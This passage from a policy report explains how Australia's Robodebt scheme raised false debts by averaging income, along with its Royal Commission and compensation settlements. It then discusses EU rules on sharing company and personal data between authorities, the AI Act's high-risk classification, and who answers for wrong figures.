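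The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In this hypothetical case, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. If she earned A$1,000, she would be entitled to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200.

| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
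| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$400 |

The alleged overpayment comes to A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The averaged amounts add up to the correct annual total, so a check on totals would not catch the error. Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, which is unlikely for someone who spends part of the year on unemployment benefit.

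The department asked people to explain a discrepancy before it set a debt, but this left them to prove that they owed nothing. The scheme examined payments to almost 900,000 people from 2010 to 2013, according to King, so some would have needed payslips several years old. The department set a debt for anyone who failed to provide enough information. It could then take the money from later benefits, a tax refund or a bank account.

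The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). That is an average of about A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The Royal Commission and the compensation

In August 2022 the Australian government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, into the Robodebt scheme. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

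Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, government lawyers pointed out that the law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon after did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. It kept the scheme running until November 2019, although a tribunal had rejected averaging in many cases.

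The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said the government should get legal advice on the whole chain of data exchange between the tax office and the welfare agency, and document every step of the two bodies' joint data-matching programmes. Where computers make decisions, it recommended a plain explanation of how the process works, a clear way to seek a review, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also said the welfare agency should stop recovering a debt while somebody disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise.

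The government accepted the recommendations on data exchange and data matching, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. One such cause may be budgeting for savings before anyone has tested the method.

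A first settlement, approved in 2021, paid victims about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled again before a court could decide that claim, and the Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026.

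The new settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. This is in addition to the money the government has already repaid. About 125,000 people have registered, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. After the litigation funder takes its A$35 million share, compensation will average about A$3,500 per person.

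If the government collected more than a person owed, they can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives and partners of someone who died can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a false debt contributed to the death. The government expects payments to start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The last should be made by July 2028.

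The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This appears to be the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected. The remainder, which excludes the cost of running the scheme, is still close to the A$1.7 billion that the government had hoped to save.

### A simple rule with lessons for AI

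Robodebt applied the same simple calculation to every record and did not use AI in the modern sense. A single example like the one above would have revealed the fault.

AI brings the same danger of deriving a fact that nobody has reported, here the fortnightly amounts. A language model might guess a more realistic pattern of earnings, such as a fruit picker working mainly in summer. This guess would probably be right more often than an even split, but it would still not be evidence of a debt, and officials might find it harder to recognise as a guess.

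More detailed data would have prevented much of the harm. An official could see from the monthly files in France's payroll system that the woman had no job for half the year.

A similar mistake could easily happen with company data. A tax office might compare the turnover in a firm's VAT returns with that in its annual accounts and bill the firm for tax on the difference. But the two figures can differ for lawful reasons, such as when the accounts cover a year that ends in June. The comparison is still useful for deciding which firms to question, as long as an official establishes the facts before anyone has to pay.

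### The Bara ruling

Sharing data can be unlawful even when the figures are correct. Kotula (2015), a legal officer at the European Commission writing in a personal capacity, describes a case from Romania. The tax authority sent self-employed people's declared income to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded arrears of health contributions from them. Smaranda Bara and many others went to court because nobody had told them about the transfer. The Court of Appeal in Cluj asked the EU's highest court whether transferring the data without telling them was compatible with EU data protection law.

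The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-201/14* (2015) requires that people be told before one public body passes their personal data to another for processing. People can check or challenge their data only if they know who has it. For instance, a self-employed translator who knew about the transfer beforehand could point out a mistake in her declared income before a health insurance fund billed her.

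A Romanian law provided for sending personal data to the fund. But it did not define the data or the transfer arrangements, which appeared only in an agreement between the two bodies, according to Agence Europe's *Prior notification needed if public administrative bodies share personal data*. EU law allowed exceptions to the duty to inform only through legislation. The constitutional complaint against Germany's ELENA had raised a similar objection.

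The ruling does not require authorities to get people's permission. Agence Europe's *No permission needed for public institutions to share personal data* (2015) reports that the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón, had explicitly said permission was not required. Consent would be a poor basis for "Only Once" because every person who refused would need a separate form. The Court did not decide whether the applicants owed the contributions, so the income data may well have been accurate.

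### What a law on sharing would have to contain

The Court applied a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced, but the basic duties remain. Under the GDPR, a legal power to transfer data still does not by itself remove the duty to inform people, according to the commentary *CJEU, Judgment of 1 October 2015, C-201/14, Bara*.

Under purpose limitation, reusing data for statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. To reuse data for an incompatible purpose, an authority needs consent or an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate to protect an important public interest, such as taxation or social security. Training an AI model on companies' reports would probably be a separate purpose, so a law that only allows two offices to exchange wage data would not automatically cover it.

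An authority's duty to inform people depends on how it gets their data. If the translator files her own tax return, the tax office must tell her which kinds of recipients will get her data and inform her before using the data for a new purpose. The health fund, which gets the data from the tax office, must normally inform her within a month. The fund is exempt if a law that applies to it expressly provides for the transfer and protects her interests.

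Parliament and the Council could therefore avoid millions of separate letters. The translator could read next to the income field that the tax office will send the figure to the health fund, which uses it to calculate her contributions. She would then learn about the transfer while she can still correct the number.

A law that merely allowed authorities to "share the data that companies report" would repeat Romania's mistake. To be safe, the law should name the data, the sender, the recipient and the purpose, and set a limit on storage. Such a law would be long, and lawmakers would have to amend it for each new use. France handles this with a government order that lists which payroll items each body receives. An EU law could include a similar list in an annex, which companies could read.

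The Digital Omnibus would change parts of the GDPR, but it is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Neither position would remove the duties that the Romanian authorities breached.

### Which company data are personal

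Much of what a limited company reports falls outside the GDPR, which protects people, not companies. But the GDPR does cover information in company files about individual directors, owners and staff.

| Information | Is it personal data? |
|---|---|
| A limited company's turnover or emissions | Normally not |
| Name and address of a director or owner | Yes |
| One employee's wage and hours | Yes |
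| A sole trader's turnover | Yes |
| Total wages of a company with 40 employees | Normally not |
| Total wages of a company with one employee | Yes, if others can identify the employee |

An authority cannot sort the data by field alone, as the last row shows, because the same field can be harmless for a furniture factory but reveal a person's salary at a small bakery.

This is in tension with collecting the furniture maker's contracts instead of its three staff numbers, because authorities would then hold records on 40 identifiable people. One compromise is to let a single authority store the contracts and send the others only the totals they need. The labour inspectorate would then get the number 40 without the names. The GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary also supports this approach.

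### Statistical, trade and tax secrecy

Other rules protect company information that the GDPR does not cover. When authorities collect confidential data only for European statistics, the EU's 2009 regulation on statistics bars them from using it for any other purpose unless the company clearly agrees. Companies answer surveys more honestly if they know a tax inspector will not see the answers.

The same regulation gives statisticians access to administrative records, so data can flow from the tax office to the statistics office but generally not back. The order of reporting therefore matters for "Only Once". The statistics office can reuse turnover figures that the furniture maker has already sent to the tax office, but if the company first reports them in a statistical survey, the tax office has to ask for them again.

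EU law protects a trade secret if the information is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A law can still require companies to give the information to an authority. However, each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, and some recipients could use the information for their own benefit. For example, a ministry that buys office furniture could drive down a bidder's price if it could see the bidder's costs in a shared database.

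Moving data to another office can also change who may ask to see them, because different disclosure laws may apply there. According to Pisonero, Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France wanted stronger protection for trade secrets in the Digital Omnibus. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the position the Council adopted in October also aims to protect trade secrets.

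Tax secrecy is mostly governed by national law. It encourages people to declare their full income, because the tax office may share the information only where the law permits. Robodebt may have broken such rules too. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission saw "a serious question" whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the income data. The tax office and the welfare agency had exchanged data for years, which may be why nobody had checked the whole process.

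The EU could not easily override the tax secrecy rules of its 27 member states. EU treaties require governments to agree unanimously on most tax laws, so a single country could probably block an EU law that opened tax files to other authorities. Governments could still change their national laws, but a company's protection would then vary by country.

EU lawmakers limited the reuse of company data in July 2026. The Commission supervises some AI systems under the AI Act, through its AI Office, and very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Officials may use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company facing a fine has good reason to refuse. If the same condition applied to all shared reports, companies could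 let authorities share harmless data and block the sharing of the rest.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, authorities may use "high-risk" systems only if the systems meet the law's strictest requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The July 2026 regulation postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the types of use most relevant to public administration, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

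Systems already in use before that date have longer to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article in the Datalawgy newsletter. Data protection law applies throughout.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do, and less on how advanced it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give examples covering many of the tasks authorities might perform with reported data.

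| Use of AI | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Assessing only companies, where the law refers to "natural persons" | Not high-risk |
| Assessing companies' claims for reimbursement of costs | Not high-risk as a benefit check |
| Non-punitive compliance checks by a tax office | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| Flagging goods at customs that may break product rules | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
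| Profiling people to detect or investigate crimes | High-risk |
| Deciding whether a person gets a benefit or must repay it | High-risk |
| Flagging a person's benefit claim for a fraud check | High-risk |
| Translating a benefit application | Exempt as a narrow, preparatory task |

Whether AI used by a tax or customs office is high-risk can thus depend on its purpose. Comparing a company's VAT returns with its accounts to find unpaid tax is an administrative check, so AI used for this is not high-risk. If the same office uses AI to profile the company's director in a criminal investigation, the system is high-risk. Purpose matters for wage data too. Software that checks a bakery's contributions may be exempt from the strict rules, but they would apply if software used the same wages to reclaim an assistant's housing benefit.

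An authority cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having an official approve each result or by splitting one system into several modules. A chatbot that only looks up facts for a benefits officer, such as an applicant's age, can be exempt, but one that interprets the law for an individual case is high-risk.

The treatment of sole traders is less clear. The European Commission counts them as natural persons even when they act in business, but one of its examples excludes a credit-scoring system for the owner of an unincorporated business if it uses only business data, even though a sole trader's business debts are also personal debts. The final guidelines should settle this, but they will not be legally binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

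Most AI that processes company reports would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. That would keep costs down for authorities, but a limited company that gets a wrong tax bill would have to challenge it under ordinary administrative law. For companies to trust the system, a law on "Only Once" would need its own requirements for testing and records.

The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt either. Reclaiming benefits is a high-risk use under the Act, but the Act applies to systems that infer their outputs from data and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26. The GDPR would be more relevant, because it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, whether or not they involve AI. Authorities that use the safer method of approving each match once and then applying it as a fixed rule should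 therefore test the rule thoroughly, even if the AI Act does not require it.

### Who answers for a wrong figure

Suppose the furniture maker types an extra zero and reports wages of EUR 14 million instead of EUR 1.4 million. The tax office misses the error and passes the figure on to a subsidy office, which concludes that the firm is too large for a grant and rejects its application.

Today, a firm refused a grant because of a wrong tax office figure would normally challenge the rejection under national law, against the office that made the decision. This is sensible, because a company should not have to find out where in a chain of databases the number went wrong. But the subsidy office may reply that it only used the tax office's figure, and the tax office that it made no decision on the grant.

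The GDPR partly settles who is responsible for errors in personal data. Each organisation that decides why and how to use the data must keep them accurate. Someone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim full compensation from any of these organisations responsible for it, and that organisation can then recover a share from the others. A limited company has no such general right for its own figures, so "Only Once" would have to create one or leave compensation to 27 national laws.

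The costs could follow the cause of the error.

| Cause of the wrong figure | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The company typed the wrong number | The company, until it reports the mistake |
| The first authority changed or mislabelled the number | The first authority |
| Officials approved a wrong match or conversion rule | The authority that approved the rule |
| The recipient misunderstood a correct number | The recipient |
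| The company corrected the number but a recipient kept the old one | The authority that failed to pass on or apply the correction |

The first row needs a limit. A firm that sends a number to one office can judge the consequences of an error, but it can't know all the decisions that a dozen other offices will base on it. If a typing mistake could lead to penalties from all of them, careful firms would use the time they saved to have an accountant check every field. It would be fairer to penalise a mistake only once, and not at all if the firm corrects it promptly.

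In Australia's Robodebt scheme, one government ran both the tax office and the welfare agency, so claimants could sue a single defendant. If a Lithuanian register sends wrong data about a company to a Croatian authority, the company might have to appeal in Croatia and claim damages in Lithuania, unless EU law makes one authority responsible to the company and lets the two governments divide the cost afterwards.

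### How a company could see and correct its data

The furniture maker first has to find the error. An online account could show the company each figure it reported, the date, every office that received the figure and each decision based on it. For this, the systems would have to log transfers, as the EU's Once-Only Technical System already does. Criminal investigators would need an exception, since seeing their requests in the account could warn a suspect.

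The correction should go to the tax office, where the figure entered the system. If the subsidy office corrected only its own copy, the next transfer could restore the wrong figure. The tax office would check the correction and send it to every recipient, and each would then review the decisions it had based on the old figure. For personal data, the GDPR already requires an organisation to tell recipients about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

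Checking takes time, so the figure should carry a "disputed" label until the tax office decides. Other offices could continue to use it for statistics, but they should not impose a fine or collect a debt based on it. This applies the Royal Commission's recommendation on disputed debts to companies. A firm could dispute a correct figure to delay a payment, but charging interest if the objection fails would remove most of the incentive.

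A business may accept a figure but dispute how an authority interprets it. If the furniture maker agrees that it employs 40 people but objects that the subsidy law refers to full-time equivalents, changing the tax office's record would be wrong. The account therefore needs one option for reporting a wrong figure and another for objecting to how an office used it.

### Whether sharing reduces errors

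Supporters of sharing can argue that it makes data more accurate, because companies that enter a figure once instead of five times have fewer chances to get it wrong. But each remaining error reaches every office that reuses the figure. Suppose 10,000 firms report one figure to five offices, and 1% of entries are wrong. Separate reporting produces about 500 wrong entries. Reporting once produces about 100, but if all five offices reuse the data without correcting it, they still hold about 500 wrong records in total.

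| | Firms with at least one error | Wrong records in all five offices |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm enters the figure five times | About 490 | 500 |
| Each firm enters it once and the offices share it | 100 | 500 |
| The same, with checks that cut errors to 0.2% | 20 | 100 |

Sharing alone leaves the number of wrong records the same, because each error now reaches all five offices. But far fewer firms have errors, and each of them has only one entry to correct. The number of wrong records falls if authorities and companies use some of the time they save to check that entry properly.

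Shared data can also reveal existing errors. Even Robodebt found some real overpayments. The settlement has a category for people whose debt, after the department recalculated it without averaging, was at least as large as the amount it had collected. Comparing tax and benefit records was therefore worthwhile, and in a lawful version the department would have asked for the fortnightly figures before claiming a debt.

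However, authorities can find such discrepancies only if they have two independent figures. If the furniture maker reports wages of EUR 14 million to the tax office and EUR 1.4 million to the statistics office, somebody may notice the difference. Once both offices use the same entry, their figures will match even if the entry is wrong. Authorities would then need other checks, such as comparing total wages with the number of employees. For 40 employees, EUR 14 million would mean average pay of EUR 350,000, which is high enough to justify calling the company.
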